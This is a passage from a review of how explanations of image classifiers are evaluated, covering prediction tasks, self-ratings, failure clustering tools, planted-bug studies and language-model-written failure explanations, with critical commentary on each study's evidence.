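Being able to match concepts is better evidence of comprehension than saying the concepts are clear. But the task didn't require participants to predict anything about the classifier, and a beak is just as easy to recognise if the classifier ignores it. Elisha and colleagues used a separate computational test to check whether the concepts influenced the output.

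### Right outputs and wrong outputs

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined whether explanations help people notice mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each, mostly on photographs of birds, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

An explanation doesn't help people debug a model if it leads them to accept wrong predictions. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. With the other three techniques, they accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong predictions.

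In a harder task, participants saw four possible species for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap. They picked the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the classifier's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

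When the classifier was wrong, participants identified its choice about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they did no better than guessing at finding the correct species. The heatmap for the classifier's choice probably looked the most convincing of the four, whether or not the choice was right. People can therefore do fairly well at forward simulation without realizing that the classifier has made a mistake. On everyday photographs that the classifier got wrong, participants identified its choice only 36% of the time and the correct class 30% of the time.

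Two of the techniques in HIVE explain a label by matching parts of the photograph to patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and did not follow the steps these models use to classify a photograph. Kim and colleagues simplified these explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. The simplified display may partly explain the poor results for those two techniques, but the objection does not apply to the Grad-CAM results.

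Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, used the HIVE approach to test IsoPartFormer, a bird classifier that processes each part of the bird separately, so the credit its explanation gives to a beak can come only from the beak's pixels. In other part-based classifiers, information from the rest of the picture leaks into each part. Thirty-three participants correctly predicted IsoPartFormer's decision 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer, two other part-based classifiers, and 38.4% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. With IsoPartFormer, they were also more confident when they picked the true species than when they did not, whereas with PDiscoFormer they were slightly more confident when wrong.

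The pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues is too small to establish their suggestion that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate. The percentages correspond to 99 answers per technique, or three per person, so IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT amounts to five answers. The only significant difference they report is with PDiscoFormer. The part-based explanations also came from different classifiers, some of which may be more predictable than others. As in HIVE, participants did worse when the classifier was wrong. With IsoPartFormer, they picked the true species 57% of the time when the classifier was right but only 43% of the time overall.

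### Feeling that one understands

Baer and colleagues' results suggest that self-ratings don't track performance, so researchers can't replace the tasks with a questionnaire. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and when they were 55% correct, 37% did. Yet average accuracy in those two groups was close to guessing, and nobody in them got more than 15 of 20 predictions right.

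Individuals' ratings were related to their accuracy only under good conditions. With fully correct heatmaps, accuracy correlated with the five rating items at 0.28 to 0.43, so people who felt they understood did tend to predict somewhat better. Most of the correlations were near zero with less correct heatmaps, and also among people who had fully correct heatmaps but got fewer than 16 predictions right. These analyses are exploratory and the groups are small. If the results hold up, self-ratings are least reliable when the explanation is poor or the person is confused, which are the cases an engineer would most want to detect.

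In HIVE, participants rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody reported doing better.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaires, tasks and computed scores in a single study. The 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that tends to highlight edges. For each of twelve kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of photographs of that kind of object the classifier labelled correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

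| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about individual photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed measures on which it came first (out of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The questionnaires showed no significant difference in satisfaction or trust. In the tasks, Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy better than both other groups and made better predictions about individual photographs than the LIME group. The computed measures, including deletion, insertion and overlap with the object, favoured Guided Backpropagation. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that people would like Guided Backpropagation most and do best with it.

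The disagreement is real, but Grad-CAM's advantage on the tasks is only two or three percentage points. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it ranks the techniques without showing that any of them helped.

Kares and colleagues then examined whether any computed measure could replace the tasks. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy in two of the three groups, which conflicts with the results of Colin and colleagues. Better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates in the LIME group. These associations are based on only twelve kinds of object, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between objects, so one or two unusual objects could have produced several of them.

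### Predicting from the picture alone

A serious weakness of forward simulation is that people can often predict the model's output without the explanation. The digit network in the 2023 survey was so accurate that anyone could predict its output almost perfectly by reading each digit and ignoring the heatmap, so even a good explanation could hardly improve their predictions. The same strategy would score zero on a test containing only digits the network misread.

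Researchers have tried several ways to stop participants from relying on what they already know. Colin and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for the wolves and the foxes, so that recognising the animal was no help. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the species, and Baer and colleagues used abstract graphs. These designs make the score easier to interpret, but they also make the test less like the situation of an engineer, who knows what a 5 looks like and sees one mistake among hundreds of correct outputs.

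A comparison group without explanations is a simpler safeguard, and it works with familiar pictures too. In the last test of the leaf scenario, people who had studied SmoothGrad heatmaps predicted 86% of outputs correctly, compared with 79% for people who had seen no heatmaps, so the 86% is less impressive than it would look on its own.

### Whether prediction is diagnosis

An engineer investigating a misread 5 already knows the output and wants to know its cause, so critics can fairly say that forward simulation, which asks people to predict the output, tests the wrong skill. HIVE's participants often identified the classifier's choice without finding the correct answer, and some of the participants who predicted best in Baer and colleagues' study named the wrong rule. That study's simulated AI also made no mistakes, so its participants had no failures to explain.

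The best reply is that a sound diagnosis helps people predict errors. If the engineer believes that closed upper loops make the network misread fives, that belief should help predict which fives in a new batch it will misread. If it doesn't, closed loops are not a general cause of the errors, however convincing the heatmap was. This test takes far less work than retraining the network, and finding the heatmap plausible does not by itself help anyone do well on it.

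Success at predicting a model's errors is weaker evidence about an explanation than failure is. If the fives with closed loops also tend to have thick strokes, the engineer could predict the errors correctly and still blame the wrong feature. To rule that out, researchers have to change one feature while keeping the other fixed, or use failures whose cause they already know.

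## The case for checking people's answers against a known cause

People can predict a network's errors and still be wrong about why it makes them. The direct way to check their understanding is to ask them for the cause and mark their answers against the known one. An assessor who believes a false explanation then gets the question wrong, whereas in the 2023 survey that belief would have counted in the explanation's favour.

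To check people's answers, researchers need to know what caused the failure, and for most failures nobody knows. They have produced reference answers by listing causes they thought likely, testing people's answers on further images, and introducing the flaw themselves.

### Sorting failures into groups

When a network misreads a single photograph, many features of the image could be to blame. If ten misread faces all have a hidden left eye, the hidden eye is the obvious candidate. Two tools sort failures into groups like this. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) presented HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, and Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) presented its successor, SAFE, in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*. They tested both on driver-monitoring networks that classify gaze direction, whether the eyes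 are open, and head pose.

HUDD groups failed images using heatmaps of the network's inner layers, on the reasoning that failures with the same cause should involve the same neurons. For each failed image, it traces the output back through the network and gives every neuron a relevance score. The scores for one layer form a heatmap of neurons instead of pixels. HUDD measures the distance between every two failures' heatmaps, then starts with each failure in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

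SAFE needs only the images that the failing network got wrong, so engineers can use it on a network they have bought and cannot open. It runs these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on everyday photographs, which turns each image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features. SAFE then compresses these to 256 numbers, groups images that lie close together, and sets isolated ones aside. Failures are therefore grouped because VGG-16 gives them similar features, and they may or may not share a cause in the failing network.

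With either tool, an engineer looks at a few images from each group and decides what they have in common. Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as something whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. They came closest to testing for one when they retrained the networks on new images that resembled each group. The head-pose network's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 68.1%, but it also rose to 66.3% with new images chosen without HUDD. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra training images and did not depend on whether the groups had identified causes.

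### A plausible cause defined without people

Simulators generated the images for these three networks and recorded the settings used for each image, such as gaze angle. The researchers could therefore define a plausible cause by calculation, using two conditions.

The images in a group must first be alike in some setting. For a setting p and a group C, the reduction in variance is

$$RR_C^p = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ within } C}{\text{variance of } p \text{ among all failures}}$$

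and it has to reach about one half. The group's average for that setting must also be close to an "unsafe value", where the researchers expected the network to have trouble. Many unsafe values are boundaries between classes, such as the gaze angle of 67.5° that separates "top left" from "top centre". Others mark poses that hide part of the face.

Suppose five misclassified eye images have gaze angles of 66°, 68°, 70°, 72° and 74°. Their average is 70° and their variance is 8. If the variance among all failures is 8,000, the variance reduction is 1 − 8/8,000, or 0.999. The unsafe gaze angles are the boundaries between classes, which are 45° apart. An average counts as close to a boundary if it is within a quarter of that distance, or 11.25°, and 70° is 2.5° away. The group passes, and the presumed cause of the failures is that the eyes are looking almost exactly between two classes.

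The table shows the share of groups that passed. The SAFE figures are medians over ten trainings of each network, while HUDD ran once on each.

| | Gaze direction | Open or closed eyes | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| **HUDD** | 86% | 57% | 88% |

Anyone can repeat this calculation, and the count doesn't depend on an assessor's taste. It does depend on the researchers' expectations, because they chose the unsafe values from what they call domain knowledge. They did not confirm these values by intervention, for example by moving a gaze away from the boundary and checking whether the error disappeared, so they cannot rule out that a group of eyes near 67.5° failed because of the lighting.

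The definition of "close" is also generous, since it includes every gaze angle within 11.25° of a boundary on either side, which is half of all possible angles. A tight group at a random angle would therefore pass half the time, and the other settings would give it more chances to pass. The share of groups of correctly classified images that pass would be a useful baseline, but the published percentages include no such comparison.

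Some of the unsafe values also look misplaced. The list for the network that classifies eyes as open or closed includes the eight boundaries between gaze directions, even though that network does not classify gaze direction. In one run, SAFE got credit for covering four of these boundaries.

However, the definition misses causes that the simulator has no setting for. The two head-pose groups that HUDD failed to explain showed faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. Most of its unexplained eye groups showed thin, almond-shaped eyes or partly covered pupils. Fahmy and colleagues considered these causes plausible too, but they judged this by looking at the pictures, and the calculation was meant to replace that kind of judgement.

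### Nineteen students and a checklist

Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people could name what the images in a SAFE group had in common. Nineteen doctoral students each saw three sets of 5, 10 and 15 images, taken from groups for different networks. For each set, they ticked statements on a list, such as "The eyes are looking middle centre", or chose "None of the above". An answer was correct if it matched the unsafe value for that group.

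With five images, 17 students (89%) were right, compared with 16 (84%) with ten and 14 (74%) with fifteen. The differences from five images were not significant (p = 1 for ten and 0.4 for fifteen), but a study this small could have missed a real decline. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that larger sets are more tiring to examine and more likely to include images that don't belong.

The scores look much better than the results for digits in the 2023 survey, where assessors often rejected every explanation, but the students had an easier task. They had to say what the pictures had in common, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. They also chose from a checklist of possible answers, whereas an engineer has to think of them.

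The answer key has the same weakness as the calculation, because it consists of the same unsafe values. Some entries are real causes. For example, the gaze network has no class for an eye that looks straight ahead, so it cannot label one correctly, and a student who ticked "middle centre" had identified why it fails. For most of the other entries, a correct answer shows only that the student and the researchers noticed the same feature. The group's next paper cites the questionnaire as showing that five images are enough for an analyst "to correctly identify the root causes of failures", which is much more than the students did.

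### Checking descriptions against the network's accuracy

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) let people answer in their own words, then checked the answers against the behaviour of a network that detected objects in photographs of everyday scenes. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, searched for groups of similar images on which the network made many errors. For comparison, a third set of groups contained randomly chosen failures.

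Fifteen computer science students with machine learning experience each examined 12 groups. They saw 20 images from each group, with the errors outlined in red, and described the kind of image on which the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students described each of the 60 groups, which produced 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then searched the dataset for images that fitted each description, confirmed up to 40 of them by eye, and calculated

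$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy on the object in general} - \text{accuracy on images that fit the description}$$

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For example, if the network found 70% of all broccoli but only 45% of broccoli on pizza, the gap would be 25 points and the description would count as correct. They could check 136 of the descriptions this way, since the others had fewer than 15 matching images.

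Only 51% of the answers were correct, even though people had studied 20 examples. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random failures, and only the difference between Domino's groups and the random failures was significant. Good grouping can therefore help people answer correctly.

The number of images that students said matched their description did not indicate whether the description was correct. On average, they said about 13 of the 20 images matched for Domino and PlaneSpot groups, compared with 9 for the random failures. But among the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions, the number of matches had almost no correlation with correctness (0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

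Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs look for errors, so they may pick failures from a group on which the network does no worse than usual. Suppose a network misses 30% of all trains, with or without snow. If the dataset has 300 trains in snow, the network misses about 90 of them, and a program could easily put 20 of those in a group. Every student would write "trains in snow", and all 20 images would fit. The description would still be wrong, because the network misses trains just as often without snow. The students couldn't tell, because they never saw the 210 or so snowy trains that the network detected.

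HUDD and SAFE are open to the same error because they group only failures. A large reduction in variance shows that the failures in a group are alike, but images with the same setting may be just as common among the network's successes.

The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. A checklist like the one in the SAFE questionnaire would hide much of this variety.

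A correct description in this study identifies where the network fails but doesn't explain why. For example, broccoli on pizza may be hard to detect because the pieces are small or because cheese covers them. An engineer could still use the description to decide which photographs to collect. The test also catches many false beliefs that an opinion survey would count as successes.

### Looking for planted bugs

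Other researchers plant a flaw to see whether people notice that a model is bad. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the flaws themselves. They trained a classifier to recognize ten bird species, using photographs chosen to make it learn the wrong features. Every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks were mostly red males, so the classifier was likely to misclassify the yellow females.

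Eighteen machine learning practitioners each spent an hour deciding whether the classifier was ready for use. They had heatmaps, lists of named features that the classifier seemed to rely on, and a table of the species it confused. They earned one point for identifying a bug and a suitable remedy, or half a point for the bug alone. They found 3.5 bugs on average, the best found seven, and about two-thirds of them were successful.

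A rating would not have revealed these mistakes. One participant looked at a few images, concluded that the classifier relied on colour for most species, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this and stopped looking. Others assumed that the heatmap showed sound reasons whenever the classifier identified a bird correctly and bad reasons whenever it didn't. Yet participants gave every part of the tool an average usefulness rating of at least 4 out of 7.

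They also seldom looked for cases where the model gave the correct label for a bad reason, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them, until the researchers prompted them. The researchers discussed four failures with participants after letting them explore freely, so the scores partly reflect this help. The study also had no group without explanations, and the table of confused species alone may have revealed some of the bugs.

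A flaw planted in the training data is also not guaranteed to be the cause of a particular error. A woodpecker photographed without a cactus might be misread because the photo is blurred. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, avoided this problem by planting the cause in the image. They altered pictures that a network had classified correctly so that it failed on them, for instance by drawing a mask over the mouth, blurring the picture or darkening it. Because the network had been right before the change, they could be confident that the change caused the error. They explain that nobody can objectively demonstrate the causes of natural failures in this way.

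They used these images to compare 99 ways of grouping failures. In the groups from the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images had the same planted cause, and the groups captured 96.7% of the causes. Such images would give a questionnaire a much more reliable answer key than the unsafe values did, but this study tested only the grouping methods, not people. Blur and darkness affect the whole picture, so people might find them easier to spot than the causes of natural failures.

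### Explanations written by language models

Describing groups of failures used to be mainly a job for people. According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods grouped the failures first and then relied on experts or captioning programs to describe them, while newer ones use AI models to label each image's attributes before grouping. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that several grouping methods find where a network fails without explaining why, and that researchers have turned to language models for the explanations.

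In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check such explanations. For each error by an object detector, the model LLaVA answered questions about the picture, and GPT-3.5 used the answers to propose a cause. GPT-3.5 then summarised the proposed causes for each group of errors. Six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance rated the statement "The edge case explanation is correct for this group". They agreed with it for 65% of the explanations, were neutral about 21% and disagreed for 14%.

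The statement is about truth, but the experts had no known cause to compare the explanations with, so their 65% is closer to an endorsement rate than to an accuracy score. The language models didn't know the cause either. They received descriptions of the pictures and a list of common reasons for detection errors, but nothing about how the detector works internally.

Yan and colleagues examined some explanations that the experts had rated poorly. One was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but it had more likely detected only part of the dog or failed because something was in the way. Reviewers could catch this error because the pictures suggested a different cause. A false cause that fitted the pictures would have been much harder to catch.

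Yan and colleagues tested the explanations more practically by using the descriptions to select extra training images for a person detector. Retraining on these images raised the detector's average precision from 75.4% to 78.5%. Selecting images by visual similarity, without any text, raised it to 78.8%. The descriptions were good enough to find useful images, but the improvement does not show that they named the right causes.

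The best models are now far ahead of GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer mistakes about what is in a picture. But a more accurate description still wouldn't show what the detector had used.

A control would help show how easily fluent text persuades people. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports a study in which 198 people rated machine-written descriptions of ordinary sets of images. Each person also rated one control description, and some controls were well written but wrong, such as a description of dogs for a set of cars. A study of failures could include false causes in the same way, but they would have to fit the pictures, or people would reject them immediately.

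Explanations of failures in ordinary software are easier to check, because a repair either passes the program's tests or doesn't. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models explained such failures, and people and another language model scored the explanations. The two sets of scores agreed closely on causes and suggested actions, but less well on brevity. Repairs succeeded more often with the highest-scoring explanations, while the lowest-scoring ones could be worse than no explanation. This may be because some failures are easier both to explain and to repair, but it may also be because anyone judging an explanation can check it against the code. An explanation of why a digit classifier misread a 5 can't be checked against the classifier's weights in the same way.

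## Whether people can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one

Someone judging an explanation of why a model misread a digit sees the image, the explanation and perhaps the wrong label, but not the computation that produced the label. Asking people could still be a reasonable way to estimate faithfulness if they tend to prefer faithful explanations to unfaithful ones. Otherwise, a high endorsement rate shows only that an explanation is persuasive. Researchers can test for this tendency by showing people explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

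Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial in which participants guessed people's ages from photographs with help from a model. People and models both do this fairly well, but they often disagree. Some of the heatmaps shown with the model's predictions explained an accurate model, some explained an inaccurate one, and some were random. Seeing the predictions improved participants' guesses, but adding heatmaps, even random ones, did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their trust in the model.

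The participants may have ignored the heatmaps rather than believed false ones. Chu and colleagues measured trust in the model, not whether the heatmaps seemed plausible. A 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues did measure plausibility, and students' ratings of the heatmaps rose without a matching rise in faithfulness.

### Dog classifiers with planted defects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heatmaps help people recognise a defective classifier. Their 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each classifier, they saw photographs of four dog breeds, each with the classifier's label and a heatmap. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely),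 and gave a reason.

Adebayo and colleagues used one sound classifier, a second whose last layer they had replaced with random weights, and a third trained on random labels. They also gave the sound classifier photographs of dog breeds it had never seen. Participants firmly rejected the classifier in these three defective conditions, nearly always because of the labels it predicted. People who can tell a pug from a Chihuahua don't need a heatmap to reject a classifier that confuses them.

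The last defect was harder to spot. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which each dog breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the classifier presumably labeled them correctly, and only the heatmaps could show that it was relying on the scenery. The table gives the average ratings.

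| | Sound classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain gradients** | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the labels and fail to identify defective models from heatmaps, which seems too pessimistic for this defect. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, and most participants said that the heatmap did not mark the part of the image they expected. But some still recommended the defective classifier, and those who saw Integrated Gradients rated it slightly higher than the sound one. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot rule out that people were suspicious simply because dogs pasted onto new backgrounds can look odd.

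Even when participants noticed the problem, they did so by comparing the heatmaps with their expectations. This worked because the heatmaps faithfully marked the background. If an unfaithful method had outlined the dogs instead, its heatmaps would have matched participants' expectations and hidden the defect.

In another experiment in the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues produced heatmaps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits. For Integrated Gradients, the visual similarity of the two sets of heatmaps was 0.69, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to zero. Yet the two networks' rankings of the pixels were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.003. The heatmaps probably look alike because a black baseline assigns no importance to black pixels, which leaves the outline of the garment visible in every heatmap.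 A viewer who approved of one heatmap because it showed the shirt would probably have approved of the other.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on the labels because dogs are familiar, and might behave differently in a field they don't know. The same applies to digits, which are even more familiar.

### A warning and a control group

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing control group and also varied what people knew beforehand. They planted a signal (a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had placed in other classes. They counted the classifier as defective if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with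 the planted signal, and as normal only if the rate stayed below 10% for every signal and every class.

The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them, chosen at random, that a dog-breed classifier might rely on such signals. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, again from 1 to 5. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction, and TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings.

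| | No warning: normal | No warning: defective | Warning: normal | Warning: defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the defective classifier, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are ineffective when the user doesn't already know which signal to look for.

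The ratings look a little better when we compare the two classifiers. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median was one point lower for the defective classifier than for the normal one, with or without a warning. People who saw only the predictions never rated the defective one lower. So the heatmaps seem to have conveyed some information, though medians on a five-point scale are crude and a rating of 3 would probably not stop a company from releasing a product. The warning made the TCAV group stricter towards both classifiers, so their rejection of the defective one doesn't show that they got better at telling the two apart.

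The heatmaps could also mislead people who knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag lit up in the heatmap of a misclassified photograph could easily believe it had caused the error, but the heatmap would look much the same if the tag had played no part. The blurred background caused the opposite problem, since no method's heatmaps scored above 0.35 even when the classifier relied on it.

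### Examples that excuse a misread digit

In the two experiments by Ford and colleagues, people rated the wrong answer for a misread digit as slightly more correct when they saw the training images behind it than when they saw unrelated digits. The effect accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings in one experiment and 5% in the other. An earlier experiment by the same group found the same effect. For right answers, the examples made no difference, with average ratings of 4.73 and 4.67 in the first of the two experiments.

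Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples show the network working consistently from ambiguous training data. If it has learned from zeros that look like sixes, reading a 6 as a 0 is an understandable mistake. But the participants rated whether the answer was correct, and it was wrong either way. They could all read the digits, so they evidently took an explanation of the error partly as an excuse for it. Trust in the system as a whole still fell as people saw more errors, and the examples did nothing to restore it.

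Real examples and unrelated ones had different effects, so people do respond to what an explanation contains. But these results don't show that people can recognise a faithful explanation, because the unrelated digits were easy to dismiss. A harder test would have used lookalike digits that had not influenced the network. Ford and colleagues also told only the group with real examples that the network had learned from numbers labelled by people, which may have contributed to the leniency.

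### Explanations with nothing behind them

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used no real model in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). Eighty people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They could change their answers after seeing suggestions from an AI that had supposedly learned from artists' names, countries and lyrics. The researchers had generated these suggestions themselves so that half were wrong. Half of the participants also received explanations, which the researchers produced by picking a random line from the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to write a justification based on it.

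Twenty-three people commented on how plausible the explanations were, and only two called them implausible. Ten found them at least somewhat plausible, and five more found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to do well. Some of the explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, and nobody pointed out that the AI could not have detected these from the names, countries and lyrics it had access to.

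The explanations had little effect on what people did. Seven people with explanations and ten without switched to the AI's suggestion at least once. Self-reported trust was somewhat higher with the explanations (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, explanations can raise ratings of plausibility or trust without making people rely on the system more.

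Other researchers have tested placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* reviews several such studies, whose results were mixed. In one, empty explanations changed people's trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. In another, empty explanations increased trust only when people believed a human had written them. When real and empty explanations raise trust equally, a survey of trust cannot distinguish between them.

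An explanation can also mislead by including too much. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers reviewed a biased model's predictions for eight people due to sit the bar exam. The explanations included varying amounts of detail that looked informative but distracted from the bias or left it out. As the title indicates, this detail led to unjustified support for the model. The profiles were not images, but a busy heatmap could plausibly impress people in the same way.

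### Reading more into a clear explanation

People can also form false beliefs about a model from an explanation that is entirely true. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) used small, transparent models to ensure that every explanation was faithful. The models estimated the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and BMI. For each of four kinds of explanation, 200 people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it did not show, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

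A bar chart of feature importance shows how much each measurement matters to the model overall, but not the direction of its effect, so readers can't conclude from it that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

People correctly judged 85% of statements about what the explanation showed when it was a plot of how the prediction changes with two measurements, and 68% when it was the bar chart. They judged 53% correctly with a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and 50% with the model's own structure. They did much worse at recognising when an explanation didn't contain enough information to judge a statement. The best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. With the bar chart and the model structure, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised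 that they couldn't tell.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people misread clear explanations more often than difficult ones, but their data only partly support this. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals more often than those of the other three explanations. However, they recognised the limits of the model structure, which was the hardest to understand, no more often than those of the bar chart or the plot. There is stronger evidence that people overinterpret explanations of every kind, including faithful ones.

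A heatmap leaves out even more than a bar chart, since it shows where the evidence is but not what about it mattered. If an assessor chooses the heatmap of a misread 5 because "the loop makes it look like a 9", the assessor has supplied that reason. The heatmap may be faithful even though the assessor's reason is false, and we can't detect this by counting selections.

### Why judging an explanation takes intuition

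Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory of why studies of explanations disagree so much. They distinguish three things that a person might understand: the correct label f(x) for an input x, the model's label g(x), and whether the model is wrong,

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) = g(x) \end{cases}$$

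Most explanations, including heatmaps, are computed from the model g alone. They can therefore help people learn how the model behaves and predict its labels when these are hidden. But Chen and colleagues prove that unless people have some intuition about the task, such explanations cannot help them judge the correct label or whether the model is wrong once they have seen the model's label.

Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the model's label is the best guess that g can provide. The explanation also contains nothing about f that was not already in g. Given the input and the model, the explanation is therefore statistically independent of the correct label, and so of the model's error. People with no idea of their own about the task can do no better than accept the model's label.

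They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and is sorting texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the association is sensible, because that depends on what the word means. A human reader can judge the association immediately.

People can use two kinds of intuition to connect an explanation to the model's errors. One is about relevance, for instance that snow should not matter when identifying a dog. The other is about mechanism, such as whether more education should raise or lower a predicted income. An explanation that violates either intuition suggests that the model may be wrong. Telling people how the model performs can help those who lack such intuitions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the explanation would add that the model is right 90%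 of the time when a certain word is important.

Digit reading is a special case, which Chen and colleagues call an emulation task because people supply the correct labels. Anyone who sees the digit and the network's label already knows whether the network is wrong, so an explanation can't help them decide that. This fits the behaviour of the people who judged the dog classifiers by their labels. In the 2023 survey, the researchers had told the assessors that every 5 was misread, so the assessors only had to judge the cause.

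The theorem is about recognising errors, but similar reasoning applies to recognising unfaithful explanations. An alien who sees one digit, one label and one heatmap can't tell whether the heatmap is faithful unless it can run the network on altered digits. A human assessor knows no more about the network, but has expectations about what the network would probably use and judges the heatmap by those.

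Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition by asking 242 crowdworkers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and a level of education, along with a model's prediction and the feature that had supposedly mattered most. For 106 crowdworkers, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B" so that they couldn't rely on intuition. This group mostly deferred to the model, agreeing with 71% of its predictions, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

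Seventy of the others believed, as the researchers had expected, that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. Suppose the model predicts a high income for someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree. In cases like this, these participants agreed with the prediction 91% of the time when the explanation highlighted education. They still agreed 84% of the time when it highlighted age, even though being young makes no sense as a reason to expect a high income. When the prediction went against their intuition, they agreed only 22% to 25% of the time.

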